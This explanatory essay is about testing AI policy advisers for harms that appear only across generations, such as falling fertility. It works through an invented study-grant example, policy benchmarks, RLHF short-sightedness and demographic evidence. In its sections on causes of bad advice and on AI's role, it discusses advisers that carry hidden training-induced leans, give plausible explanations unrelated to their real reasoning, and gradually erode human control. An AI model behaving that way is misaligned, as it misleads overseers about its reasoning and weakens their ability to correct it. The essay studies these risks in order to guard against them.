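# Evaluating AI policy advice whose harms appear only across generations

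## What is being checked, and why ordinary tests miss it

Governments have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can read laws and research and then write policy proposals. An *AI adviser* is an AI system that recommends or drafts policy for people who keep the power to decide. A minister can reject advice that looks bad, but that power offers much less protection against advice that looks good for twenty years and turns out, in the thirtieth, to have damaged the country.

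The United Arab Emirates has given AI an unusually explicit advisory role in government. In June 2025 its government announced through the Dubai Media Office that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet and of all federal boards from January 2026. In September 2026 the Cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised systems. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, these systems assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and present recommendations. The statement gives no time horizon for the assessments.

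Britain's use is more modest. Nesta, an innovation charity, built Policy Atlas, a tool that finds and summarises policy evidence from around the world. Forty users at the Department of Health and Social Care and ten at the Cabinet Office have tried it on live policy questions. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that they valued it mostly for getting a quick overview and seeing what other countries had tried. One research officer said the tool saved a great deal of time finding evidence, but weighing the evidence took as long as before. In the United States, ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model and go from idea to complete draft in 30 days. If drafting gets faster but weighing the evidence doesn't, each proposal will probably get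 less scrutiny than it used to.

### Slow harm

A *slow harm* is a harm to a population, a culture or an institution that becomes visible only after decades, often to people born after the policy began. It differs from ordinary policy failures in three ways. First, each person who takes part consents. Second, the participants gain at first, by measures they themselves care about. Third, the damage comes later and falls on the group or institution as a whole, as when a population ages faster than it can support or children stop learning a regional language.

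These marks matter because they prevent the warnings that governments normally rely on. People who agreed to something and benefited from it rarely protest or sue. An evaluation after five years comes back positive, and it is correct about what it measured. When the damage appears, the people it harms may never have heard of the policy that caused it.

A policy can go badly wrong even when its results appear quickly and critics object loudly. Laura Gilbert, who has worked on policy inside the British government, describes an example in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026). In 2014 the Ministry of Justice split the probation service of England and Wales in two and handed part of the work to 21 private companies, which it paid by results. Data on reoffending takes two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute it to a particular company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in benefits,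 but the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million. Gilbert sees the deeper problem as the lack of any early signal, which meant the damage became visible only after the money was spent. The reform had no AI adviser, and it was not a slow harm in the sense used here, because probation staff objected from the start and the results were visible within years. A slow harm has a delay more than ten times as long, and nobody has an obvious reason to object.

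### The study-grant example

The *study-grant example* is an invented case with simple arithmetic. A country has 100,000 births a year. Its *completed fertility*, the average number of children born to women of one birth cohort by the end of their childbearing years, is 1.8. The education ministry asks an AI adviser how to raise young people's earnings. The adviser recommends a voluntary grant for longer study in big cities, and the ministry adopts it. Half of each cohort accepts the grant, at about age eighteen. They rate the scheme highly, and five years later they earn 6% more than they would have without it.

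The ministry doesn't know that takers will have 0.3 fewer children each than they would otherwise have had. Since half the cohort takes the grant, the average falls by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, from 1.8 to 1.65. About 50,000 of each year's births are girls, 25,000 of them later take the grant, and together they have 7,500 fewer children.

A woman who accepts at eighteen reaches the end of her childbearing years at about forty-five. The ministry therefore can't observe the first cohort's completed fertility until about 27 years after the launch, and by then 27 more cohorts will have had the same offer. An evaluation in year five might well find fewer births among the women who accepted. But students usually put off having children, so a sensible evaluator would expect most of these women to catch up.

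People could dispute whether a fall in fertility to 1.65 is a harm. The country was already below replacement level, the fertility at which each generation replaces itself (about 2.1 children per woman where few die young), and some people would welcome a smaller population. The example assumes that the country would have considered the fall a serious harm if anyone had pointed it out. It measures the fall against the *baseline* of 1.8, which is what fertility would have been without the policy.

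### What current tests measure

If the ministry had wanted to test its adviser first, it could have looked to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers have built several for AI systems that work on policy. The one closest to real advice is PubRec-Bench, from Cardiff University, which Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) describe in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*. They extracted 493 recommendations from 110 official reports on care homes in the UK, on foster care and adoption in the US, and on serious incidents involving British children, and paired each recommendation with the evidence behind it. In one pair, the evidence is that a care service's plans were still drafts, and the inspectors recommend making clear who must carry out annual reviews of residents, and by when.

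The researchers gave the evidence to three language models (GPT-4o, Command R+ and a small version of LLaMA 3) and had each write its own recommendation. Experts with experience of government policymaking then rated a sample of GPT-4o's answers from 1 to 3 on four criteria:

- fluency;
- coherence, meaning whether the recommendation makes logical sense;
- relevance to the evidence;
- agreement with the recommendation that a human had written.

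The experts also judged whether or not each recommendation was "actionable", meaning that an agency could put it into practice as part of a policy. When the model worked from instructions alone, without a sample answer to imitate, its average scores were about 2.9 for coherence, 2.8 for relevance to the evidence, and 2.5 for agreement with the human version. The experts judged around 60% of the recommendations actionable.

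The study-grant recommendation would do well on nearly all of this. It is coherent, it follows from the evidence on earnings, and a ministry could carry it out next year. Edwards and colleagues suggest that later versions might also rate level of detail, feasibility and sensitivity to context, and the grant would pass those too. Comparing it with a human-written recommendation does not help much either, because the benchmark does not record how the human one turned out. Someone could find out in at least a few cases. For example, the care-home evidence above mentions an action plan from 2012, so the recommendation attached to it has probably had years to succeed or fail.

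Two other benchmarks test whether a model can read policy. *POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses official texts in Chinese and English for three tasks: finding and explaining a clause, proposing a solution to a concrete problem, and judging whether something complies with the rules. It scores each answer by its similarity in meaning to a reference answer, and a second language model passes or fails it. The best system, DeepSeek-R1, passed 77% of the time. The paper uses the term "false success" for an answer that looks reasonable but departs from the intent of the provisions or oversteps the rules. This resembles the problem with the study grant. However, the benchmark judges answers against the policy text itself, so an answer that is faithful to a harmful policy passes.

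The pass-or-fail rule can even penalize the warning that the ministry needed. The judging model must look for, among other things, information that the reference answer doesn't cover, so an adviser that added an unrequested paragraph about birth rates would risk failing.

The third benchmark, PolicyBench, is much larger, with about 21,000 questions on Chinese and American policy. In *PolicyLLM*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions into memorisation, understanding and application, and tested 11 models. The best model averaged about 66%, and the models generally did better at applying policy than at recalling its details. Most questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that such formats can't capture all the ambiguity and value judgement in real policy analysis.

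None of the three benchmarks examines the consequences of a recommendation, and the choice of material would make that hard to add. Yang and colleagues used texts from roughly the past five years. Bao and colleagues went back to 2000 but concentrated on the latest decade and removed policies that newer ones had replaced. These choices are reasonable for testing knowledge of current policy, but they leave out most of the policies old enough for a slow harm to have appeared.

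The models in these tests are old, and newer ones would presumably score higher. But higher scores wouldn't show whether a model's advice causes harm over generations. Yang and colleagues raised a small model's pass rate from about 53% to about 95% by training it on 2,500 of their own examples, none of which covered a policy's effects on people. The scores are useful because an adviser needs to read and draft well, but a ministry would be wrong to treat them as evidence that the advice will still look good in thirty years.

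### How training on approval leaves the same gap

Language model training has a similar blind spot. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. Everything the language model learns from this process comes from judgements people made within minutes of reading an answer.

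Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) introduced the term *alignment myopia* in their paper *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They define it as a narrow focus on immediate preferences, with too little attention to later consequences. They argue that RLHF does not account for consequences that are delayed or that build up over many interactions. Training a model on written principles reduces the dependence on raters, but still generally means judging one answer at a time.

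Most of the paper compares the near-term benefits of AI tools with their possible long-term harms. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised productivity and then gradually eroded the doctors' expertise. It also describes how tools that help individuals can harm the group. AI can help one person come up with ideas, but wide use of the same tools makes everybody's ideas more alike. This fits the pattern of a slow harm, because people use the tools willingly and benefit early, and no single user would notice what was being lost.

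The paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. It is about people who chat with AI systems, so applying it to government advice is an inference. That seems fair, because the raters who approve a policy memo during training are even further from its effects than someone rating a chat about their own life. A model trained this way won't necessarily give short-sighted advice. Language models are trained on a great deal of demography, and if asked directly how a study grant might affect births, one could well give a good answer. But the training signal does little to encourage a model to raise the matter when nobody asks.

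A test can cover a longer period and still miss the harm. Denton and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media and video sites. Platforms first tuned these systems for clicks. Once it became clear that clicks were a poor guide to what users wanted in the long run, many platforms switched to retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. Retention covers a longer period but can reward addictive use. The ministry could repeat this mistake by replacing its satisfaction survey with a ten-year record of how many people take the grant. Uptake would stay high throughout while completed fertility fell.

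### Mistakes, omissions and acquired preferences

The study-grant memo could have come about in three quite different ways.

It could be an honest mistake. The adviser considered births, relied on studies from a country where students live with their parents, and concluded that the effect would be close to zero.

It could be an omission. The ministry asked about earnings, the adviser answered about earnings, and neither mentioned children. This is perhaps the most likely explanation, given how current tests and training work.

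Or the system could have acquired a preference in training. If the people who rated its answers tended to favour advice that moves the young towards cities and careers, the system may now tend to give such advice, even if no one intended it. The preference would also show up in advice on housing, transport or childcare. A consistent direction like this across many recommendations, each defensible on its own, can be called a *lean*.

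The ministry would receive the same memo in all three cases, perhaps word for word. Asking the adviser for its reasons doesn't show which case applies, because a system can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what shaped its answer. So the checks have to work without knowing the cause. They look at what the advice would do, and at how the adviser behaves over many cases, before trying to work out why. The cause matters more once a check has found a problem, because better data corrects a mistake and a broader question corrects an omission, but an acquired preference puts all of the adviser's other recommendations in doubt.

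### The order of the work

Evaluators first have to define the harm, because every later step needs something to measure. For the study grant, someone has to decide before the launch that completed fertility matters, which baseline to use, and how large a fall would count as harm.

Evaluators can also test the adviser itself before the ministry acts on any of its advice. They can give it past decisions whose long-run results historians and demographers already know, and check a large number of its recommendations for a consistent bias.

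The specific recommendation then needs to be examined separately. A simulation can trace what might happen if people follow it for several generations, but its reliability depends on its assumptions about how they will behave. Early results from a pilot can correct some of those assumptions. They can also help predict outcomes that are decades away, if the early measurements correlate with the later ones.

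People who did not commission the advice should review all of this before the government adopts the policy, while it is still easy to reject. After adoption, the government has to keep monitoring it. This is the longest task, taking about 27 years for the first cohort alone in the study-grant example.

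## How voluntary, useful advice adds up to a harmful shift

In the study-grant example, the ministry wants higher earnings, the students want to study, and both get what they want. Fertility can still fall, because many individual choices can add up to an effect that nobody intended. This happens through several mechanisms, and one policy can trigger more than one of them.

### Small choices

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known demonstration in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). He placed two kinds of counters on a board to represent households from two groups, gave every household a mild preference about its neighbours, and moved the dissatisfied ones to empty squares.

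The sixteen-square grid below shows how this works. Six households belong to group A, six belong to group B, and dots mark empty squares. A household's neighbours are those on adjacent squares, including diagonally. Every household is content with an even mix and moves only if the other group outnumbers its own among its neighbours.

```
Start        After five moves
A B A .      A . A A
B A B A      B A A A
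. B A B      B B . .
A . B .      . B B B
```

The A household in the bottom-left corner has a single neighbour, a B, so it moves to the top-right corner, the only empty square that suits it. The B in the second row now has five A neighbours and three B neighbours, so it moves to the bottom row. That leaves the B in the top row with one B neighbour out of four, so it moves to the left edge. The A in the third row then moves into the gap in the second. Finally, the B at the right end of the third row, which was content at the start, now has twice as many A neighbours as B neighbours, so it moves down to the corner.

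After five moves, every household is content, and the average share of a household's neighbours who belong to its own group has risen from 42% to 81%. A different order of moves would give a different final board, and a model this small proves little about real cities. But Schelling ran many versions on larger boards and repeatedly found much more separation than anyone had asked for. A survey beforehand would not have predicted this, because all twelve households would truthfully have said they were happy in a mixed neighbourhood.

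Another economist, Alfred Kahn, described a similar problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). His example was the loss of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York. Travellers chose between train, car, bus and plane one trip at a time, and too few chose the train to cover its costs. The railway ended the service, although the train was the most reliable way in and out of town in bad weather. Residents might well have paid something to keep it, but nobody offered them that choice.

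The eighteen-year-olds in the study-grant example don't get to make the larger choice either. Each decides only whether to accept a grant, and one woman having 0.3 fewer children lowers her cohort's average by 0.000006. Most women who accept may not be affected, since an average of 0.3 fewer children could mean that three in ten have one child fewer and the other seven have as many as they would have had anyway.

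### Costs to people outside the choice

A choice can also harm people who had no part in it. For example, when many couples use sex-selective abortion to have sons, each gets the son it wanted, but many men in the next generation can't find wives.

The study grant could do harm through pensions. Suppose each generation of workers pays for the retirement of the generation before it. With completed fertility at 1.8 and replacement level at 2.1, each worker supports 2.1/1.8, or about 1.17, pensioners. If fertility falls to 1.65, each supports about 1.27, or 9% more. People who take the grant keep their 6% rise in earnings, but the heavier burden falls on everyone's children, including those of people who refused the grant and had large families. Tax on the higher earnings would offset part of this burden. An evaluation that follows only the participants will measure their higher earnings but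 miss the burden on the next generation.

### Compounding

Each generation's children become the next generation's parents, so a constant reduction in fertility has a growing effect. If there is no migration, rates stay constant and generations last 30 years, each generation is the size of the previous one multiplied by completed fertility and divided by 2.1. After three generations the country has 100,000 × (1.8/2.1)³, or about 63,000, births a year without the grant, and 100,000 × (1.65/2.1)³, or about 48,500, with it.

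| Generations after launch | Births a year without the grant | Births a year with the grant | Shortfall against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| 1 | 85,700 | 78,600 | 8% |
| 2 | 73,500 | 61,700 | 16% |
| 3 | 63,000 | 48,500 | 23% |

The first shortfall, about 7,100 births, is a little smaller than the 7,500 calculated earlier because dividing by 2.1 allows for girls who die before they can have children and for the slight excess of boys at birth.

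Most of the fall would have happened anyway. Annual births drop by 51,500 over the three generations, and the grant accounts for 14,500 of that. Without the grant, the country would still have reached 48,500 births a year, but about fifty years later.

The same arithmetic applies to a culture. Suppose 80% of the speakers of a minority language pass it on to their children. The government then offers free places at nurseries where staff speak only the national language. Parents like the nurseries, the children do better at school, and the share of speakers who pass the language on falls to 65%. Along one line of descent, the chance that the language survives three generations falls from 0.8³, or 51%, to 0.65³, or 27%.

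A constant rate is probably too optimistic here, because children have less reason to use a language as its speakers become fewer. The loss is also harder to reverse than a fall in births. Later generations can have more children whatever their parents did, but a family that has lost a language can regain it only if someone learns it from outsiders.

### Delay, and early figures that mislead

The number of births depends on how many women are of childbearing age and how many children each has. If earlier generations had large families, there are many young women, and the population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement level. Demographers call this *population momentum*.

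Suppose the study-grant country starts with 7.2 million people: 3 million under thirty, 2.4 million between thirty and sixty, and 1.8 million over sixty. Everybody lives to ninety. With the grant, the population rises to 7.8 million after one generation and returns to 7.2 million after two. Annual births have fallen by 38% by then, but a minister who looked only at total population would have seen no net decline in sixty years. In the third generation, the population drops to 5.7 million, compared with 6.7 million without the grant.

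The United States may be in the early part of such a curve. *Declining Birth Rates in the US* (Hotchkiss and Partey, 2026) reports that the country's total fertility rate reached a record low of 1.6 in 2024. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a pro-family research group, still projects that the population will grow until the 2050s if fertility keeps falling, and until the 2080s if it stabilises. Immigration presumably contributes to that growth, along with population momentum.

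The total fertility rate can be misleading. It is the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she gave birth at a given year's rate for women of that age, so it drops when women postpone births, even if they later have just as many. *Are 40-Year-Old Women About to Start Having Tons of Kids?*, a post on the blog Empirical Questions, gives an extreme example in which everyone in their twenties decides on New Year's Day 2030 to wait until thirty to have children.

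More gradual postponement has a similar effect. Suppose the grant left family size at 1.8 but the average age at which women give birth rose by a tenth of a year every year. About a tenth of each year's births would move to later years. A standard formula from the demographers John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney gives a total fertility rate of 1.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.62 for as long as the postponement continued, after which the rate would return to 1.8. The temporary 1.62 is lower than the 1.65 in the study-grant example, where completed fertility has fallen, so a harmless delay can produce a worse early figure than a permanent loss.

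Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real loss of births as a delay. In the 1990s fertility fell below 1.3 children per woman in much of southern, central and eastern Europe, and in most of these countries it rose again in the following decade. Much of that rise came from a slowdown in the postponement of births, as Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*. Americans are now debating whether their own decline is a delay or a loss. About 3.6 million babies were born in the United States in 2025, down from 4.3 million in 2006. *The New York Times is wrong about the birth rate* (The Argument, 2026) disputes the newspaper's claim that a boom of older mothers will make up the difference.

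### Preferences that follow the policy

Suppose the ministry asks the first women who took the grant, now forty-five, whether they regret having fewer children, and most say no. They have built their lives around their work, their friends and a city, and their friends have small families too. Their answers are sincere, but the policy helped produce them, so they are weak evidence that it did no harm. The philosopher Jon Elster examined this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), using the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that people adjust to what is available.

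Researchers disagree about whether preferences have driven the real decline in births. In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, Kearney and Levine (2025) argue that preferences are largely responsible. They describe "shifting priorities", in which changing norms about work, parenting, gender roles and leisure have made parenthood less central to adult life. Hotchkiss and Partey compared American generations at the same ages and found that the desire to have children had fallen dramatically only in Generation Z, the youngest group, while medical difficulty in having children had increased in every generation since the baby boomers. The Institute for Family Studies reports that the number of children Americans want has fallen much less than the number they have.

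A satisfaction survey can show an evaluator that people want more children than they have. But if the number they want has fallen along with births, the survey can't detect the change, and only a record of what people wanted before the policy began would reveal it.

### Institutions that can't turn back

Reversing a policy takes people who understand it. Suppose the ministry has 200 experienced analysts, loses 5% of them each year and replaces none, because the AI adviser can cover their drafting. It never loses more than ten people in a year. After 20 years, 72 remain (0.95²⁰, or 36%). After 27 years, when the first cohort's completed fertility becomes known, 50 remain. Those 50 would have to notice the result, work out the cause and design a replacement policy, and new recruits would need years before they could help much.

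The loss of human skill can start before the AI system is good enough to justify it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how AI could erode human influence without a sudden takeover, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe "anticipatory disinvestment". Once a task looks likely to be automated, companies and individuals have less reason to develop human skill in it, which makes automation more likely.

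Meanwhile, other people come to depend on the grant. Universities expand to take the extra students, landlords build for them, and parents plan around the money. A government that wanted to end it after thirty years would face opposition that did not exist at the start.

### Do societies correct themselves?

People might answer the compounding arithmetic by saying that no trend lasts ninety years. If children become scarce, perhaps housing gets cheaper, employers compete for parents, and births recover. Demographers once assumed something similar. Wilkins (2019), in *Low fertility*, a review for the United Nations Population Fund, notes that the classic account of the transition from large to small families expected fertility to settle at replacement level.

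Ciganda and colleagues directly checked whether low fertility corrects itself. They identified 55 countries and territories where the total fertility rate had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but only eight of those have kept their recovery, and the other 32 have fallen back below 1.5. More than half of the 55 are now at or below the lowest level they had reached by 2006.

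The United Nations model moves projected fertility in low-fertility countries towards a long-term level. Its developers first estimated that part of the model from 21 countries where fertility had already risen, 19 of them European. An evaluator who uses these projections to judge a policy therefore assumes some recovery in fertility.

Ciganda and colleagues built an alternative without that assumption. They trained a small neural network on fertility histories from 230 countries and territories to predict fifteen years of a country's fertility from the previous twelve. Starting from 1995, 2000 and 2006, its central forecasts were about as accurate as the UN model's. It predicts that fertility will rise slightly where it is lowest and keep falling where it is above about 1.5. The study-grant country would be in the falling range with or without the grant, so the constant rates in the table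 may be too favourable. But the forecasts cover only fifteen years, or half a generation.

Completed fertility is a better test because postponement can't distort it. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) report that completed fertility has not rebounded where it has fallen low. They add that policies to encourage births can greatly change annual figures while hardly changing how many children women have over their lives. Both economists also contributed to *Does Fertility Stabilize At Low Levels?* (Coffey, Geruso and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) paper that examines the question using annual, cohort and regional data.

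Completed fertility sometimes rises. American women born in 1978 had 2.20 children on average, compared with 1.99 for those born in 1958. But that rise began close to replacement level, so it is weak evidence that fertility could recover from 1.65.

Another NBER paper from the same month, *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026), examines the wider trend. It fits a model to 236 countries since 1950 and separates a worldwide component from country-specific trends. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), 219 of the country trends are downward and none is levelling off.

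Groups with large families might eventually outnumber everyone else, but only if their fertility stays above replacement level. According to one of the papers summarised in After the Spike's *Related Research*, if even the higher-fertility groups come to want, and have, too few children to replace themselves, populations will probably shrink under any model of how family size passes between generations.

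Even a full recovery in fertility would not reverse the earlier fall in births. Births in the study-grant country would settle at about 78,600 a year if fertility returned to replacement level after one generation, but at 48,500 if that took three generations. *Long-term population projections* (2024) makes the same point about the world's population, whose eventual stable size would depend on when a recovery started.

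A society could also adapt to having fewer people, and the evidence for this is more reassuring. The Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026) summarises research by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues, who found that lower birth rates have raised output per worker. This finding weakens any claim that a smaller next generation must be poorer, but output per worker is not enough to determine whether population decline is a harm. The finding also doesn't apply to other kinds of loss, such as a language dying out or a ministry being left without analysts.

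I would not rely on self-correction as a safeguard, at least for fertility. It may happen, but the record gives a ministry little reason to plan on it.

### Finding the cause: the smartphone studies

Somebody has to find out what went wrong before anyone can deliberately correct it. Recent research on smartphones shows how difficult that can be, even with excellent birth records. People chose to buy the phones and liked them, and no government planned an effect on births.

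From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could buy an iPhone only through the AT&T network. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) used this restriction as a natural experiment, comparing births in areas with and without AT&T mobile broadband before and after the launch. They used statistical methods to make the two sets of areas more alike at the outset. As a check, they repeated the analysis with areas covered by Verizon and Sprint, which didn't yet sell the iPhone, and found no effect.

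They estimate that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5–8.0% among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2–6.6% among those aged 20 to 24, with smaller reductions at older ages. They attribute 33–52% of the decline in the general fertility rate (births per thousand women aged 15 to 44) to the phone's spread. In unadjusted figures reported by KRDO, a Colorado news station, the teenage birth rate fell about 26% between 2007 and 2011 in counties with broad coverage and 14% in those with limited coverage. A second new study also links smartphones to falling births, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Smartphones Might Be Playing a Role*.

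The explanation is less certain than the comparison. Myers and Hooper suggest that phones replace time spent together in person, and national surveys of time use and sexual behaviour are consistent with that. The epidemiologist Alison Gemmill accepts in UCLA's *Smartphones arrived just before the US fertility rate plunged* (2026) that phones may contribute to later and less stable relationships, but points out that housing costs, education, work and gender norms were changing at the same time. The check with other networks addresses part of this objection, but it would not rule out a change that happened to affect AT&T's areas in particular.

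Some of the missing births may only have been delayed. A woman who was twenty in 2010 will not turn forty-five until 2035, so nobody yet knows how many. Many people would also count fewer teenage births as a benefit.

The study appeared nineteen years after the iPhone, and it was possible only because a commercial contract had left part of the country without the phone for a while. A ministry that offers its study grant everywhere on the same day will have no areas without the grant to compare.

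### What AI adds

None of these mechanisms needs AI. But AI advisers could make the resulting harms more widespread and harder to notice.

One reason is that many governments may consult the same model. Suppose twenty governments each have an adviser with a 10% chance of overlooking a particular slow harm. If the advisers err independently, about two governments will adopt the bad policy, and the other eighteen will serve as a comparison. If all twenty use one model, there is a 90% chance that none of them adopts it and a 10% chance that all of them do. The expected number of mistakes is two in both cases, but a shared mistake leaves no unaffected country among the twenty to compare against. If the harm is a fall in births, it might then look like part of a worldwide trend.

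Buying models from different companies may help less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that on one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The study tested benchmark questions, not policy advice, but models that learned from much the same text could easily overlook the same effects on births.

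AI can also make it harder for a society to notice problems. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, discusses public consultations. Officials have often treated a well-argued letter as a rough sign that somebody cared enough to write it. Once AI systems can write such letters for everyone, officials may misjudge what the public thinks, even though no letter is fraudulent. For example, they would find it harder to notice the concerns of parents worried about school closures among a million polished submissions.

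Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they can't ignore people's needs for long. If AI replaces that work, the dependence ends and deliberate steering weakens too. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to respond to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. They also describe a version in which people stay rich and the economy grows while human influence over it shrinks, so the usual indicators give no warning.

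This argument is theoretical, and its most extreme conclusion, a permanent loss of human control, goes far beyond anything a study grant could cause. A sceptic could reply that people can use AI systems to defend their interests, for instance by having one check every new policy for effects on births. Kulveit and colleagues answer that making each system do what its user wants is not enough, because competition will still push companies and governments to leave people out of decisions. It is unclear how strong that pressure will be. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think the institutional damage doesn't depend on full automation and is already visible to some degree.

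Some of the analysts who write a ministry's policy have taken the grant, have children at the schools that might close, or speak the minority language at home. They may raise a problem that nobody asked them to look for. If an AI adviser replaces most of them, the ministry loses those objections unless it arranges for someone else to make them.

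## Deciding what counts as harm to people not yet born

Suppose somebody warned the ministry that its study grant would lower completed fertility from 1.8 to 1.65. One official might call that a disaster, another a private matter for the women concerned, and a third good news for the environment. More careful measurement won't settle their disagreement, so somebody has to write down what would count as harm before anyone tests the adviser or its advice.

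The timing matters because long-run studies produce many results. An evaluator who checks twenty unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking bad by luck, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent harm. A ministry that likes its policy can also hide a harm, for instance by comparing 1.65 with a neighbouring country's 1.5 instead of with the baseline of 1.8.

### Who is harmed

Most of the people who will live in the smaller, older country, and who seem the obvious victims, would not exist without the grant. The European Union's Erasmus programme, which has helped students study abroad since 1987, has already had this kind of effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* reports a European Commission finding that more than a million babies may have been born as a result. Most of them would very probably not exist if neither parent had taken part.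 A grant that draws half of each cohort to big cities would change who meets whom on a much larger scale.

In "The Non-Identity Problem", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit explained why deciding what counts as harm is awkward for anyone who wants to protect future people. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so parents who had conceived a month later would have had a different child. A large policy changes when people conceive and with whom, so after a century or two there may be nobody alive who would have been born without it.

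In Parfit's main case, Depletion, a community uses up resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for two centuries than it would have been under conservation, and then much worse for many centuries. The people who live in the worse period still have lives worth living, and they would never have been born under conservation. The choice is therefore worse for nobody who ever lives. Most people still think there is some moral reason against it, and the *non-identity problem* is the problem of explaining what that reason is.

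The problem doesn't apply to everyone the grant affects. A woman who is eighteen at the launch exists whatever the ministry does, and so does the classmate who refuses the money. Both will draw pensions some fifty years later, when fewer workers are paying for them. An evaluator can count that as harm on almost any view. Views differ about the much larger number of people born later.

People who hold a *person-affecting view* accept Parfit's reasoning and keep the principle that a bad act must be bad for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson described this view as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. David Boonin concludes that choices like Depletion are not wrong, and suggests that they only seem wrong because a low quality of life normally means that somebody has been made worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*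 replies that people still think Depletion wrong when they firmly distinguish having a low quality of life from having been made worse off. More alarmingly, Parfit (2017) points out that narrow principles of this kind imply that it would not be worse if there were no people at all.

On *impersonal views*, the value of an outcome depends on how well lives go, whoever lives them. Parfit defended a view close to this by comparing two medical programmes. One treats pregnant women, so that 1,000 children a year escape a disability. The other advises women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that 1,000 healthy children are born instead of 1,000 different, disabled ones. Only cancelling the treatment would be worse for any particular child, but Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile.

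That comparison is fairly easy because the number of children is the same either way. The study grant changes the number, and impersonal views then conflict. Suppose that three generations after the launch, there are 63,000 births a year and each person has a wellbeing of 10 without the grant, compared with 48,500 births a year and a wellbeing of 10.5 with it.

| Way of comparing | Without the grant | With the grant | Verdict |
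|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 630,000 | 509,250 | harm |
| Average wellbeing | 10 | 10.5 | benefit |
| Total wellbeing above a critical level of 9 | 63,000 | 72,750 | benefit |

On the total view, the grant is a harm unless it makes lives about 30% better. But that view also implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the average view, it would be wrong to have a very happy child if everybody else were even happier. The critical-level view avoids some of these problems by counting only wellbeing above a fixed level. But its verdict on the grant changes at a level of about 8.3, and there is no agreed way to choose the level. The view can also rank a world of modestly good lives below a world of lives not worth living.

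On *rights-based views*, future people will have rights once they exist, and acts today can violate those rights. Philosophers including Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman argue that an act can harm people without making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On one version, an act harms people if it leaves them below a decent minimum. The comparison is with how well off they ought to be, so the act can harm them even if they would not have existed without it.

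Parfit doubted that rights alone could settle what counts as harm to people not yet born. A man whose mother was fourteen when he was born wrote angrily to *The Times* because a politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive, and he could have waived any right to a better start. Rights also don't cover losses that leave people above the minimum. In one version of Parfit's Depletion example, later people are still much better off than we are, so it is hard to say that anyone has violated their rights. The same may well be true of the study-grant country. Children who are never born have no claim based on rights, since it is implausible that anyone has a right to exist.

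In practice, an evaluator can measure what happens to the population, whoever its members turn out to be, and then state on which views the result is a harm. This doesn't require deciding which view is right, a question philosophers have left open for forty years.

### What consent covers

The women who take the grant agree to it, and their agreement matters a good deal where their own lives are concerned, but it has to be informed. The ministry can't tell them that they will have, on average, 0.3 fewer children, because it doesn't know. If the application form gave that figure, an eighteen-year-old could accept the likelihood of a smaller family along with the move to the city.

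She still couldn't consent to a national average of 1.65 on everyone's behalf. A parliament could put the total effect to a vote, which is probably the closest the living can come to consenting, but the voters would also be deciding for people who can't vote, object or bargain. Hauser (2025), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that people often cooperate because the other side can return the favour, which a distant generation can't do. In the experiments Hauser reviews, many people gave up some of their own gains for later generations, but a minority who refused could ruin the result for everyone.

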